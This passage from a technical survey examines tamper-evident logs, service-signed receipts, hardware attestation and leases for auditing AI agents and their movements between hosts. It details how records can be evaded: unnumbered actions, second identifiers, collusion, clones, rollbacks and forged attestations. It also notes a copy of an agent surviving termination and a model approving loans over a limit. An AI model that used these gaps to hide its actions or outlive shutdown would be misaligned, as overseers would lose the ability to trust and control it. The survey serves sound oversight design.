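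A general standard for public logs has the same limit. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes SCITT, a system for logging signed statements about products, mainly software. The IETF published it in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first level of its standards track, so unlike AGTP-LOG, it has been reviewed and approved by the IETF. AGTP-LOG uses SCITT's format for its proofs.

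In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement and sends it to a log called a transparency service. The service checks the statement against a published policy, adds it to the log, and returns a signed proof. The service does not have to understand the statement, which may be encrypted. Birkholz and colleagues accept that this cannot stop an issuer from lying, but a false statement stays on record under the issuer's name.

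Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, applies the system to AI agents and tries to make omissions visible. This too is an individual draft, published in April 2026 and due to expire in October unless Emirdag renewed it. The agent's operator signs a record of every "material action", such as a payment, a contract or access to regulated data, and an independent custodian keeps the log. Each agent has its own hash chain of records, numbered consecutively from zero. The custodian must reject any record whose number is not one higher than the last.

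Suppose an agent makes five payments, numbered 0 to 4, and the operator wants to hide payment 3. If the custodian already has record 3, the operator cannot remove it. If the operator has signed record 3 but not sent it, the custodian will refuse record 4.

But the operator can also choose never to record the fourth payment. The fifth payment then gets the number 3, and the chain has no gap. Emirdag argues that a gap or an odd time would reveal suppression even if an attacker controlled the software that captures the actions. This is true only if the attacker intervenes after the action has a number. The rule can show that the custodian has every numbered record, but not that every action got a number. An operator could also run the agent under a second identifier, since each identifier has a separate chain.

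The time rules have a similar gap. The operator must submit each record within 300 seconds of capturing the action, but Emirdag sets no limit on how long after the action the operator may capture it. An operator could therefore record Monday's payment on Friday without breaking the rules. The auditor would at least see the delay if the operator gave both times honestly.

Like AGTP-LOG, the profile has no entry for movements between hosts. An operator could define its own "departure" and "arrival" actions, but the records identify a long-term deployment, not a running copy. If two copies share an identifier, their actions go into one chain, and an auditor can separate each copy's actions only if the operator fills in an optional field for the running copy.

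Because Emirdag uses a hash chain instead of a tree, somebody with an old proof also has to follow every later record to connect it to the current end of the chain. That is fine for an agent with a hundred payments but slow for one with millions. Emirdag says the latest chain hash gives the same guarantee as a Merkle inclusion proof. The hash does fix the record's place in the chain, but it doesn't remove this extra work.

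To protect private data, the profile replaces some values with their hashes before signing. Karjoth and colleagues added a random number to the airlines' prices before hashing them, but the draft does not call for this step. Anyone who can read the record could therefore find a price or account number by hashing guesses until one matches.

Emirdag is stricter than Hood about who keeps the log. Emirdag considers the guarantees against tampering void if the operator and the custodian are the same organisation. Separate organisations can still collude to invent or suppress records. Emirdag requires the custodian to show everybody the same log, but the profile includes no witnesses to check this.

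### Comparing records from several parties

A missing record is most likely to be found if another party also recorded the event. Kühlewind and Birkholz base their auditing architecture on this idea. The user's software, the agent and the outside service each produce their own records, and every record contains an identifier for the whole task and a pointer to the previous event.

In the flight example, the airline's record of the booking would point back to a request from the booking agency. If the agency has no record of that request, the auditor knows what is missing and whom to ask. A numbered chain written by the agency alone could not reveal the missing record. The method depends on every agent passing on the task's identifier. If the agency's agent drops it, the booking looks like the start of a new task.

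The three designs divide the work differently:

| | AGTP-LOG | Emirdag's profile | Kühlewind and Birkholz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main events | creation, status changes, revocation | payments, contracts and other material actions | conversations, actions, hand-offs of authority, changes in permission |
| Source of the records | the platform | the agent's operator | users, agents and services |
| Log keeper | the same platform | an independent custodian | one or more transparency services |
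| Protection against split views | witnesses and monitors, in a later revision | the custodian's duty to show one version | comparison of several logs |

Kühlewind and Birkholz also want records logged before they leave the system that produced them, or as soon as there is a connection, which leaves less time to rewrite them. To protect privacy, the log can store a hash of a conversation instead of its text, which stays elsewhere. Even then, the entry shows that an interaction took place and roughly when. Services could also use the shared identifier to connect a person's activities. To prevent this, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier so that only the auditor can read it, or using a different one for each service.

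Their architecture is also an individual draft, last revised in September 2026. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May request for an IETF meeting towards setting up a working group on the subject. Its supporters, from Ericsson, Microsoft and Germany's Fraunhofer institute for secure information technology, planned to reuse existing standards for permissions, attestation and transparency logs, and to add a common format for audit records.

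The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July and published no reason in the request's history. But AUDIT still got a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses for early discussion of a topic, at the San Francisco meeting in November. The agenda set aside 30 minutes for open discussion of the group's scope and charter, and presentations of particular technical solutions were not allowed. Such a session does not by itself create a working group, and a working group would still have to agree on a record format before AUDIT could produce a standard.

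## Sello: receipts signed by the service an agent reaches

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) objects that even an independent log keeper can store only what it receives, and in most systems the agent's operator decides what to send. Monitoring products such as Langfuse and LangSmith collect their data from inside the agent's own process, so a compromised agent writes the record of its own actions. An operator can also edit the record before anyone else sees it. Signing the record doesn't help much because, as *PCM* (2026) points out, an agent that signs its own results can mark them however it likes.

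Figuera's alternative is a protocol called Sello, in which the services that the agent calls write and sign the records. Figuera compares this to Apple's Find My network. An AirTag has no internet connection, so passing iPhones report its location in encrypted messages that only its owner can read. Sello's records likewise go to the agent's owner, the person who deploys it and for whom it acts. Figuera treats the operator, which may be a separate company that runs the agent for the owner, as a possible opponent.

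### From a call to a receipt

An agent that calls a service usually presents an authorisation token, a short signed document that shows what it may do. In Sello the token also contains the owner's public encryption key and a list of logs. The agent can't swap in a different key, because that would break the token issuer's signature. If the agent books a flight, the steps are:

1. The airline verifies the signature on the token.
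2. The airline books the seats or refuses.
3. The airline writes the body of a receipt, with the type of action, the time, the result, a hash of the request and a hash of the reply.
4. The airline encrypts the body with the owner's public key.
5. The airline adds a short unencrypted header and signs the whole receipt with its own private key.
6. The airline submits the receipt to a public log, which returns an inclusion proof.

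Figuera lists four properties that Sello combines: the receiving service signs the receipts, only the owner can read their contents, the receipts go into a public log with witnesses, and the owner can find them without relying on the operator. None of the seven other systems in Figuera's comparison has all four. The comparison seems to underrate Signet. Figuera says Signet's tool servers sign responses with their own keys, but the table doesn't list Signet as having signing by the receiver.

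In Sello's threat model, an attacker may control the agent and all the operator's machines, read the whole log and fill it with junk. But the attacker doesn't have the services' signing keys or the owner's private key, and at least one of the services the agent calls is honest.

A receipt takes up 467 bytes however large the request was, because it contains only hashes of the request and reply. On an Apple M2 laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. An owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. Figuera measured this with a mock log on the same computer, so the figures exclude network delay. To avoid delaying the agent, Figuera suggests that services answer it first and submit the receipt in the background, but if a service crashes between the two steps, the action will have no receipt.

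### What the owner and outsiders can see

To find the receipts, the owner hashes the token and asks each log for entries whose header contains that hash. For each result, the owner checks that it came from the log named in the header, verifies the inclusion proof, looks up the service's public key in a signed registry, verifies the signature, and decrypts the body.

The receipt's body may still lack details the owner wants. If the agent ordered 100 seats instead of two, the receipt contains a hash of the order but not the number of seats, unless the airline put it in an optional field. The owner needs the text of the order, perhaps from the agent's own log, to check against the hash. If the agent's log has an order for two seats and that order doesn't match the hash in the receipt, one of the two records is wrong.

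Outsiders can't read the receipt's body, but they can see which service signed it, the hash of the token, and roughly when the receipt entered the log. They could watch an unidentified agent use a bank, then a clinic, then an airline. Every service that receives the token can also compute its hash and look up the agent's other visits. An airline could find out which competitors the agent had called, which is the kind of leak that Karjoth and colleagues tried to prevent in 1998. Using a different token for each service would prevent this, but the owner would have to run more searches.

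The owner also can't tell whether a search returned every matching receipt. If a log holds 20 and returns only 10, those 10 still pass every check. Figuera suggests three remedies: the log could sign a statement that the results are complete, the owner could download the whole log, or services could send each receipt to several logs.

This matters because Sello's reference log is Rekor, a public log run by the software-signing project Sigstore. Figuera already doubted that Rekor could search for token hashes. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the new version has no search index, so an owner would have to read the log in bulk or rely on someone else's index. Rekor v2 also no longer returns signed timestamps, which Sello needs to tell whether a service signed before or after its key was revoked. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes the replacement, a separate time-stamping service.

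### Two machines that log each other

Sello's receipts cover calls to services, not movements between hosts. But a host that takes in an agent is also a receiver, and it can sign for the arrival while the previous host signs for the departure. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, worked out this kind of mutual logging for messages between any machines. Applied to the agent's move from A to B, it works as follows:

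1. A writes the departure in its own hash-chained log. It sends the agent to B along with a signed copy of the log's latest hash.
2. B checks A's signature, writes the arrival in its own log, and sends back a signed copy of its own latest hash.
3. A keeps B's reply as evidence of the arrival.

Each host now has the other's signature on a log that records the hop, so neither can delete that entry without leaving evidence. Other machines, called A's witnesses, collect the hashes A has signed, fetch its log, and rerun its software on the recorded messages to check whether A behaved correctly.

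PeerReview distinguishes exposing a machine, which requires proof, from suspecting it because it hasn't answered. It guarantees that every honest machine will eventually suspect a machine that never acknowledges a message from an honest one. If a machine breaks the rules in a way that affects an honest machine, at least one of the dishonest machines involved will eventually be exposed or remain under suspicion. An honest machine never exposes another honest machine or suspects it forever.

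These guarantees hold only if messages between honest machines eventually get through, each machine has a key tied to a lasting identity, and each dishonest machine has at least one honest witness. The software must also give the same results when rerun on the same inputs. A program that only sends and receives agents can do this, but a language model often doesn't.

If up to 10% of 1,000 machines may be dishonest, each machine needs 100 witnesses to guarantee that every dishonest machine has at least one honest witness. By Haeberlen and colleagues' formula, five witnesses each are enough if a 1% risk that some machine has only dishonest witnesses is acceptable.

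### When the two sides disagree

Without PeerReview's extra evidence, an auditor who compares the records of A and B may find any of three mismatches. Each has at least four possible explanations:

| Mismatch | Accident | A is dishonest | B is dishonest | An outsider interfered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| departure from A, no arrival at B | the network lost the agent, or B's record is late | A never sent the agent | B kept the agent and denies it | a thief intercepted the agent |
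| arrival at B, no departure from A | A crashed before saving its record | A sent a copy in secret | B invented the arrival | a thief sent a stolen copy in A's name |
| both records, but different state hashes | A and B wrote out the same state in different formats | A signed for one state and sent another | B changed the state before hashing it | somebody altered the agent on the way |

In the first case, A may be able to show that it finished uploading the agent. But the checking software in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) accepts a claim of receipt only with the receiver's signature, so a successful transfer or a log entry is not enough.

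PeerReview lets A send the agent again through B's witnesses. If B is honest and missed the first delivery, it can accept the agent and sign for it. If B doesn't answer, the witnesses suspect it but can't expose it, because a slow network would look the same. Resending a mobile agent also has a risk that resending an ordinary message doesn't, because B will have two copies if it secretly kept the first.

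The second mismatch is easier to resolve if the hosts followed PeerReview's procedure. The auditor asks B for the signed hash that came with the agent. If B has it, A committed itself to a log containing the departure and must produce that log or be exposed. If B doesn't have it, B should not have recorded an arrival, whether it invented the visit or accepted a copy of the agent from someone other than A. Someone who steals A's private key can still frame A.

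In PeerReview, receiver B recomputes sender A's hash from the message that arrived and discards the message if A's signature doesn't match. An agent altered in transit would therefore leave no arrival record, instead of two conflicting records. Ordinary movement records have no such rule, so when the state hashes differ, the auditor needs both the data A sent and the data B received. *Compliance Receipts Profile* (Gomes Marques, 2026) proposes a field to show that two agents' records match byte for byte, even if an attacker controls a system between them.

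*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes recording a mismatch or a missing statement against both parties. That seems fair for a single incident. If B's records repeatedly disagree with those of several unrelated hosts, while those hosts' records agree with one another, B is more likely to be at fault, though the other hosts could be colluding.

### Signing for your own part of the journey

Companies often can't join up their logs. In their August 2026 framework for agents that work across organisations, Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. They recommend a shared way to identify who is behind each agent, a shared tamper-evident log, and a signature from each participant on the record of what its own agents did within its systems. They say the signature proves only that the participant committed to the record's accuracy, not that an action happened.

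This differs from Sello because each organisation again records what its own agents do. The commitment is still useful. If a booking agency signs that its agent ordered two seats and the airline signs that it received an order for 100, neither can quietly change its account when more evidence turns up. But the organisations must first accept common rules, and nobody can make them on the open internet.

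### Receipts from a gateway

*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway checks each call against a policy and signs its decision, along with the tool's name, the time and, optionally, a hash of the policy. The paper is an individual IETF draft, last revised in August, and is mainly for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools.

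Farley warns that an "allow" receipt shows only that the gateway permitted an action. If the gateway let an agent book a flight, the booking could still have failed because the airline's website was down. Showing that the booking went through requires a second receipt, issued after the call returns.

Gateway receipts can record actions that the gateway blocks, which Sello's receipts can't. If the gateway stops an agent from deleting a database, the database service never receives the request and has nothing to sign. Farley's format also has entries for the start and end of a session or a sub-agent, which could serve as launch and termination records.

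The weakness is that whoever runs the gateway, possibly the operator, controls the key. Farley therefore tells readers to count a supporting statement as independent only if it has a valid signature from a key they know to be outside the gateway's control. Two gateways can also evaluate the same action separately and include the same hash of it in their receipts, so an auditor can match the receipts. In one test, eight receipts from two systems matched this way.

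Even a well-built log kept by the operator can have these limits. Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, describes a system that holds back a payment until the record of its approval is safely stored, which closes the gap that a crash can leave in Sello. In a test on loan applications, a model approved six loans above the lender's limit. An ordinary agent paid all six, while the version with Janus paid none. But Janus checks the amount the agent declares, so if the model misreads a request for 40,000 as 4,000, Janus checks 4,000. Arslan also acknowledges that Janus can't rule out a split view.

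### Why would a service issue receipts?

Figuera writes that services would not sign receipts in 2026, and puts Sello's adoption at zero. A service that signs receipts has to look after a signing key, and it gives customers signed evidence that they could use against it in a dispute. The technical work is not the main obstacle, because Sello's Python package, released in June, lets a developer add receipts to a tool with a few lines of code. *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) addresses a similar problem in mutual logging, where selfish machines may not do their share of the work.

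Figuera sees three ways this could change: laws could require receipts, customers could pay more for services that issue them, or payment systems could make them a condition of getting paid. Of the two that need no new law, payment systems look more promising because sellers already have a reason to document what they deliver. *Signed Offers & Receipts*, an extension to the x402 payment protocol for web services, has a server sign its price offer and then sign a receipt when it returns a successful response. The receipt covers only the paid request, not the agent's other actions.

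Compensation schemes could add to the pressure on services to sign receipts. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) proposes automatic payouts to people harmed by an agent's actions. A claim can qualify for automatic settlement if the service signed the receipt or somebody can independently replay it. Evidence from the operator alone goes to review. Customers would have a reason to prefer services that sign, but the benefit to the services is indirect.

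### When the service has its own interests

The service that signs a receipt can have a stake in the deal, unlike the notary Figuera compares it to. An airline selling seats to an agent, for example, can sign a receipt for 100 when the agent asked for two, and under Sello the owner has no signature from the agent's side to compare it with. PeerReview handles this better because the sender also signs the message. For important orders, a signed request and a signed receipt together are much stronger evidence than either alone.

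A service can also invent a second purchase by signing another receipt for the same request. Sello counts receipts as one event if they have the same service, token, action, hashes and time to the second. However, the service writes the time on each receipt, so it can avoid this rule by using a different time.

If the service and the operator collude, they can produce a complete false record. Figuera's defence is to look for receipts from other services. For example, a real flight booking should also produce a receipt from the payment company. This works only if the payment company issues receipts and isn't colluding too.

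### Actions that leave no receipt

An agent that deletes files on its own host, copies itself to another machine or calls a service that doesn't use Sello produces no receipts, so its owner sees the same empty log as if the agent had done nothing. The operator could also use its own account with an airline, so that the receipt never appears under the owner's token.

Figuera proposes comparing receipts with the agent's own log, which may contain calls that no service signed for. Figuera takes such a gap to mean that the agent is lying or the service is colluding, but the service may also have crashed or never adopted Sello. The comparison can't reveal an action that neither the agent nor the service recorded.

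Another proposal is for certain services to issue a receipt every few seconds, whether or not the agent calls them. Missing receipts would then suggest that somebody was blocking them. Figuera has not built this and notes that an operator could block these receipts too. Even if they all arrived, they would show only that the services were running.

For the same reason, Sello can't replace a termination record. Suppose the agent on host C makes its last receipted call at 11:25. The receipt shows that somebody used the token then, but not that the caller was this copy of the agent, that it was running on C, or that it stopped afterwards.

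## Moving a running agent between machines: attestation, copies and the TRACE standard

In attestation, hardware signs a statement about the software it is running. This provides evidence of which program was running on a machine, which a host's signature or a service's receipt does not. Attestation also weakens the 1990s designers' assumption that an agent could never keep a private key on a machine its operator didn't trust.

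### How a processor vouches for software

Many server processors from Intel and AMD can encrypt part of their memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. An enclave is a protected area that holds one part of a program, while a confidential virtual machine protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system).

Each processor also has an attestation key, and the manufacturer issues a certificate that ties this key to a genuine chip. If an auditor wants to know what is running on host B, the steps are:

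1. The auditor sends B a random number.
2. B's processor hashed the software as it loaded it into the protected area. It now signs this hash, known as the measurement, together with the random number.
3. The auditor checks the signature, the random number and the certificate.
4. The auditor compares the measurement with the hash of the software that ought to be there.

The random number stops B from replaying an answer it gave last month, before somebody changed the software.

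The last step requires a list of acceptable measurements, which a bank dealing with an unfamiliar agent won't have. IETF's *RFC 9334* (2023), the general architecture for attestation, therefore separates the verifier, which judges the evidence, from the relying party, which acts on the verdict. IETF's draft *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (May 2026) defines a common format for verdicts, so a service can apply one policy to several makes of processor. A service that relies on a verifier has to trust it as well as the processor's manufacturer.

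Most systems check the measurement only when the software starts. The *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, points out that an attacker may still take over a program that started in a trusted state. MITRE wants hosts to keep producing evidence while the program runs. The July draft, *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), divides that evidence into three layers: the processor and its firmware, the software as loaded, and the software's behaviour while running. The third layer is the most difficult because software on the machine has to collect the evidence, and an attacker who controls that software can falsify the evidence.

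### What attestation adds to an arrival record

Record 3 of the six-record log is a statement that the agent arrived at B with code c and state s1. Only B signed it, so B's owner could have written it without running the agent.

Suppose instead that the agent's software creates a new key pair inside the protected area as soon as it starts. The processor includes a hash of the public key in the attestation, and the private key never leaves the area. If the software signs the arrival record with the private key, an auditor knows that the signature came from software with measurement c running on a genuine chip, and that B's owner couldn't have produced the record by typing it in.

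The dishonest airline that owns B also couldn't change two seats to 100 in the protected memory. It could still give the agent false prices, cut its network connection or switch the machine off.

Attestation is much weaker evidence of where the agent was. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can divert the connection so a client checks the attestation of a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects real systems, including the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

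If an agent were diverted while moving from machine A to machine B, the result could be worse than a false log entry. A would check a valid attestation from B and record a departure to B, while the agent's state and secrets went to someone else's machine.

An attestation can often identify the individual chip, but someone still has to keep a reliable list of which building each chip is in and who owns it. An arrival record is therefore stronger with two signatures, one from the protected software as evidence of what ran, and an ordinary one from B's owner, who is then answerable for saying that it ran there.

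### What a TRACE record contains

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a specification for putting this kind of evidence into records about AI agents. OPAQUE, a confidential computing software company, contributed it to the Linux Foundation. The foundation announced on 25 August that it would govern the project, and names AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute as OPAQUE's co-developers (Linux Foundation, 2026). The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, hosts the technical work.

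The specification combines existing standards instead of inventing new cryptography. Its outer envelope is the Entity Attestation Token, an IETF format for signed claims about a device or its software. The sample record in PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* describes an agent that processes payments, and these are its main fields:

| Field | Content in the sample | Standard for this part |
|---|---|---|
| subject | the agent's name | SPIFFE, for naming running software |
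| model | provider, model name, version, hash of the weights | SPDX or CycloneDX, for listing components |
| runtime | type of processor, measurement | none listed |
| policy | hash and version of the rules, and whether the system enforces them | none listed |
| data_class | "confidential" | none listed |
| tool_transcript | hash of the tool calls, and their number, 3 | MCP or A2A, for connecting agents to tools and to each other |
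| build_provenance | the build tool and a hash of its output | SLSA, for showing how someone built a program |
| appraisal | the verifier's verdict, "affirming" | EAR, for attestation results |
| transparency | link to an entry in a public log | SCITT, for logging signed statements |
| cnf | a public key | none listed |

Most of these fields would be useful to an auditor. A hash of the policy, for instance, lets a company show which spending limit was in force when the agent placed an order, as long as the company kept the text of the policy.

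One signature covers all the fields, but they are not equally reliable. The processor directly attests to the measurement. Most of the other details come from software, so their reliability depends on that software and whoever configured it. For example, a processor cannot determine whether data is confidential, so somebody has to choose the label.

The model field is a harder case. The sample names a Claude model and gives a hash of its unpublished weights. A customer who reaches the model over the internet can't calculate that hash, and an AMD processor running the customer's harness can't measure a model in Anthropic's data centre. The hash would have to come from Anthropic, ideally with an attestation from the machines that run the model.

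The sample also appears to contain an error. Its issue time, written as a count of seconds, converts to 23 June 2025, but the link to the public log contains the date 23 June 2026. This hardly matters in an example, but in a real record the signature would be valid despite the mismatch, and the auditor would have to find out which date was right.

### What TRACE leaves out

The sample has no fields for departure, arrival, the next host, the agent's state or the previous record. Records from A, B and C would show that approved software ran three times, but only their issue times would suggest an order. Intel's Anand Pashupathy, quoted by the Linux Foundation, says companies need evidence of "where it is running", among other things. The sample's closest equivalent is the address of a certificate at AMD, which in its full form would identify a chip but not its location or owner.

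Several running copies could share one name, as in Emirdag's profile, because the subject is a role, "payments-processor". Their public keys would tell them apart if each copy made its own key, but not if somebody had copied the key with the rest of the agent.

A host could supply the missing parts by including the hash of a TRACE record in an ordinary movement record. The movement record would contain the hop and its place in the chain, and the TRACE record would describe the software and the policy.

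In *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026), OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says that if TRACE is generally adopted, people can prove what agents "actually did". That claim goes beyond the sample record, which contains a hash of the tool calls. The project's reference software enforces policy when an agent calls a tool through MCP, so an action that takes another route may not appear in the transcript. A call in the transcript may also have failed at the other end.

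Mboizi (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that, according to the project's documentation, TRACE doesn't record a model's chain of thought or protect against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. Mboizi adds that a record doesn't prove that the model's decisions were correct, safe or legal.

TRACE is still at version 0.1, and its developers warn that they may make incompatible changes before version 1.0. The Linux Foundation counts nearly 135,000 downloads of the Python package in ten weeks. That is far more than the Passage Protocol had, but automated build systems also download packages, so the figure doesn't show how many companies produce records.

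### Handing over memory, secrets and counters

The encryption that protects an agent from B's owner also makes the agent harder to move. Encrypted memory copied from B to C is unusable because C's processor has different keys, so B's protected software has to transfer the agent explicitly.

An enclave in Intel's SGX can save data to disk by "sealing" it, which means encrypting it with a key that only that enclave on that processor can obtain. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) shows that moving an enclave's memory to another machine without the sealed data can lose that data or undermine the enclave's security.

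A careful move from B to C goes roughly like this:

1. Protected software on B and on C attest to each other. B's software checks that C has a genuine processor with current firmware and runs an approved program.
2. The two agree on an encryption key that is tied to both attestations, so that nobody can deliver the same package to a third machine.
3. B's software stops the agent and disables the copy it is about to leave behind.
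4. It sends C the memory, the agent's private keys and the values of any counters.
5. C's software loads everything, seals the saved data again for its own processor, and starts the agent.

The counters need to move because sealing doesn't show how old the data is. B's owner can replace today's file with last week's, and the enclave will still decrypt it. A developer can prevent this with a monotonic counter, which can only go up. The enclave raises the counter at each save and writes the new value in the file. If the counter is at 7 and the file contains 5, the file is out of date.

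C's counter is independent of B's. If it starts at 0 when the agent's latest file is marked 7, the agent must either reject its own data or stop checking. The software on C can solve this by adding 7 to its own counter's value.

Before sending anything, B's software can disable the old copy by deleting the counters that copy depends on. SGX never recreates a deleted counter, so if B's owner later restarts the enclave from an old file, the enclave cannot find its counter and does not run.

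Intel's newer technology for confidential virtual machines, TDX, builds a similar rule into the processor's trusted software. The virtual machine at C can't start until B sends a cryptographic start token. After sending it, B can resume its own copy only with an abort token from C, which shows that C has abandoned the move. AMD leaves the choice of destination to a "migration agent", a second protected virtual machine whose identity appears in the attestation of the one being moved.

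These rules risk losing an agent to avoid running two copies of it. If C fails after B has issued the start token, and can never send an abort token, B has to keep its copy frozen and the agent is lost. Letting B resume after ten minutes would lose fewer agents, but it would sometimes leave two copies running, because B can't tell a dead machine from a broken connection.

An AI agent that calls a remote model is often simpler to move, because its state may be little more than a text file. C can start a fresh copy of the software and load the file. The private keys are still the difficult part. A separate key service can hold them and release them only to software that passes attestation. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describes this arrangement for a model's confidential weights and stresses that the permission has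 to stay current after the first release. The operator of a key service for agents would also have to check whether B's copy still had the keys before giving them to C.

### One identifier, two valid paths

A move can go wrong even if nobody lies. Suppose B sends the agent to C at 10:05, using software without start and abort tokens. C starts the agent at 10:06, but its confirmation never reaches B. B treats the move as failed, discards its departure record and starts the agent again. At 10:20 it sends that copy to D. The copy is a clone, a second running agent with the same state and keys as the one on C.

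A rollback, or restart from an old state, can happen on a single machine. Suppose the agent saves its state at C at 11:00 and ends at 11:30, and C signs the termination record. After a power cut, C's recovery system restarts the agent from the 11:00 file. That file predates the termination, so the restarted agent has no record of it and leaves for D at noon.

In both cases the records branch, with a prime mark (') for those on the second branch:

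```
Clone:     1 - 2 - 3 - 4 (B to C) - 5 (at C) - 6 (ended at C)
                    \
                     4' (B to D) - 5' (at D)

Rollback:  1 - 2 - 3 - 4 - 5 (at C) - 6 (ended at C)
                            \
                             6' (C to D) - 7' (at D)
```

Every signature and hash on every branch is correct. After the clone, one set of records shows the path A, B, C, and the other shows A, B, D. After the rollback, one path ends at C and the other continues to D. All the branches have the same identifier, and attestations wouldn't distinguish them either, since each copy is the genuine software running on a genuine processor.

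An auditor who has both branches will see that two different records contain the same previous hash, but either branch alone looks like a normal journey. A log keeper could catch the conflict by refusing a second successor to any record, much as Emirdag's custodian rejects a number it has already received. This works only if both branches reach the same log.

The damage depends on what the agent was doing. If it bought two seats at 11:15, the copy from 11:00 has no record of the purchase and may buy two more. A spending limit stored in the agent's own state also resets, so an owner could exceed it by repeatedly restarting the agent.

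### Counters and leases

A monotonic counter would have stopped the rollback at C if the agent had raised it when ending. The file from 11:00 would then have held a lower value than the counter, and the software would have refused it.

Counters have practical drawbacks. When Sinisa Matetic and colleagues tested Intel's counters in 2017, each increase took between 80 and 250 milliseconds, and the memory behind the counters wore out after about a million writes. An agent that saved its state every second would reach that limit in about 12 days. If a crash happens after the counter has gone up but before the new file is complete, an honest owner may also lose the agent, because the software will reject the last good file as out of date.

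Matetic and colleagues proposed that a group of machines keep counters for one another. An attacker would have to reset the whole group to roll one machine back. Updating these shared counters is faster than writing to Intel's, but enough of the group has to be online whenever an agent saves its state.

A counter on B does not track copies on D. To prevent clones on different machines, an outside party has to decide which copy is live. A lease service does this by granting permission to one copy at a time, for a short period. Suppose the copy at B holds lease number 7, which expires at 10:07. When the agent moves to C, B gives up its lease and C receives number 8. If B then restarts its copy by mistake, the service refuses to renew number 7.

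The leftover copy may not detect that its lease has expired, especially if B's owner pauses it just after it checks the time and resumes it an hour later. So the airline or bank at the other end should also check the lease, and reject number 7 once it has seen number 8. A host such as D should do the same before it accepts an arrival. The waivers that Warnier and colleagues designed in 2008 had a similar effect on a single hop, because A would sign only one onward move for B.

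Leases cost money and make agents less reliable. With 10,000 agents renewing every 30 seconds, the service has to answer about 333 requests a second. If the service goes down, every agent that follows the rules has to stop when its lease runs out. If a host crashes without giving up a 60-second lease, its replacement may have to wait up to a minute. The service's operator can also see when each agent moves and possibly where, which is the same privacy problem a central registry has.

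This scheme assumes that the operator wants only one copy of the agent. Companies often run many copies to handle more customers, and each copy then needs its own identifier and lease. The scheme is probably excessive for an agent that reads web pages. It makes more sense for one that controls a bank account, where two copies with the same authority can each spend the full balance.

### Why a termination record cannot rule out a surviving copy

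An agent's software can sign a termination record only while it is still running, so the record is at best a statement that the agent is about to stop. Anything that signs afterwards is outside the protected area and usually under the control of the host's owner. Attestation therefore strengthens arrival records more than termination records.

Even a true termination record covers only one copy of the agent. The record from C doesn't cover a file saved at B, or a clone on a machine that never signed anything. To show that no copy survives, an auditor would have to inspect every disk and processor that might hold one, which is impossible on the open internet. If the agent consists of a public model, ordinary software and a page of instructions, anyone with all three can start it again.

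A termination record can offer better evidence that the agent's private key is gone than that the agent itself is gone. If the key has only ever existed inside one protected area, the attested software can erase it before stopping, which gives an auditor reason to believe that nobody will sign with it again. This reasoning fails if a backup exists or the software ever exported the key. Moving the agent as described above requires exporting the key at least once, so each earlier host must also have erased its copy.

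A lease service can add a statement that it will never grant another lease for the identifier. This promise comes from a party other than the host, but like a revocation in AGTP-LOG, it stops a surviving copy only at services that check. A company that has shut down an agent usually cares mainly about whether the agent can still spend the company's money or read its mail. Closing the lease and cancelling the agent's passwords and tokens does more to prevent that than a signed statement from C.

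### Attestation keys taken from working processors

An attestation can be trusted only if the processor keeps its key secret. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published attacks that extracted attestation keys from widely used Intel server processors. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory modules and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The encryption always produced the same output for the same data at the same address, and the researchers used these repetitions to work out the key.

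Intel and AMD replied that they did not design these protections to withstand attacks that require physical access to the machine. That is a fair description of the products, which are largely meant to protect a cloud customer's data from other customers, hackers and the cloud company's own software. It is less reassuring for movement records, because the auditor wants to check B's owner, who has physical access to B.

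Someone with an extracted key can sign any measurement, including one for software that isn't running or an agent that doesn't exist. The resulting TRACE or arrival record would look correct to any verifier that still accepted the key. Manufacturers can revoke a stolen key, as with ordinary signing keys, but only after somebody reports the theft.

An attestation is therefore more trustworthy from some hosts than from others. A large cloud company with guarded buildings, thousands of customers and no interest in a particular flight booking is unlikely to physically tamper with a server to forge one record. An operator that keeps the server in its own office and faces a lawsuit over the booking has the access and the motive to do so. An auditor should treat an attestation from that operator's server as little better than the operator's own signature and look for other evidence, such as receipts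 from the services involved or a rerun of the disputed step.

MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* considers using protected hardware to verify agreements between rival nations, and identifies the difficulty of auditing that hardware as the biggest problem. An outsider can compare the measurement of open-source software with its published code, but nobody outside the manufacturer can easily check a finished chip in the same way.

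### The right software with hostile instructions

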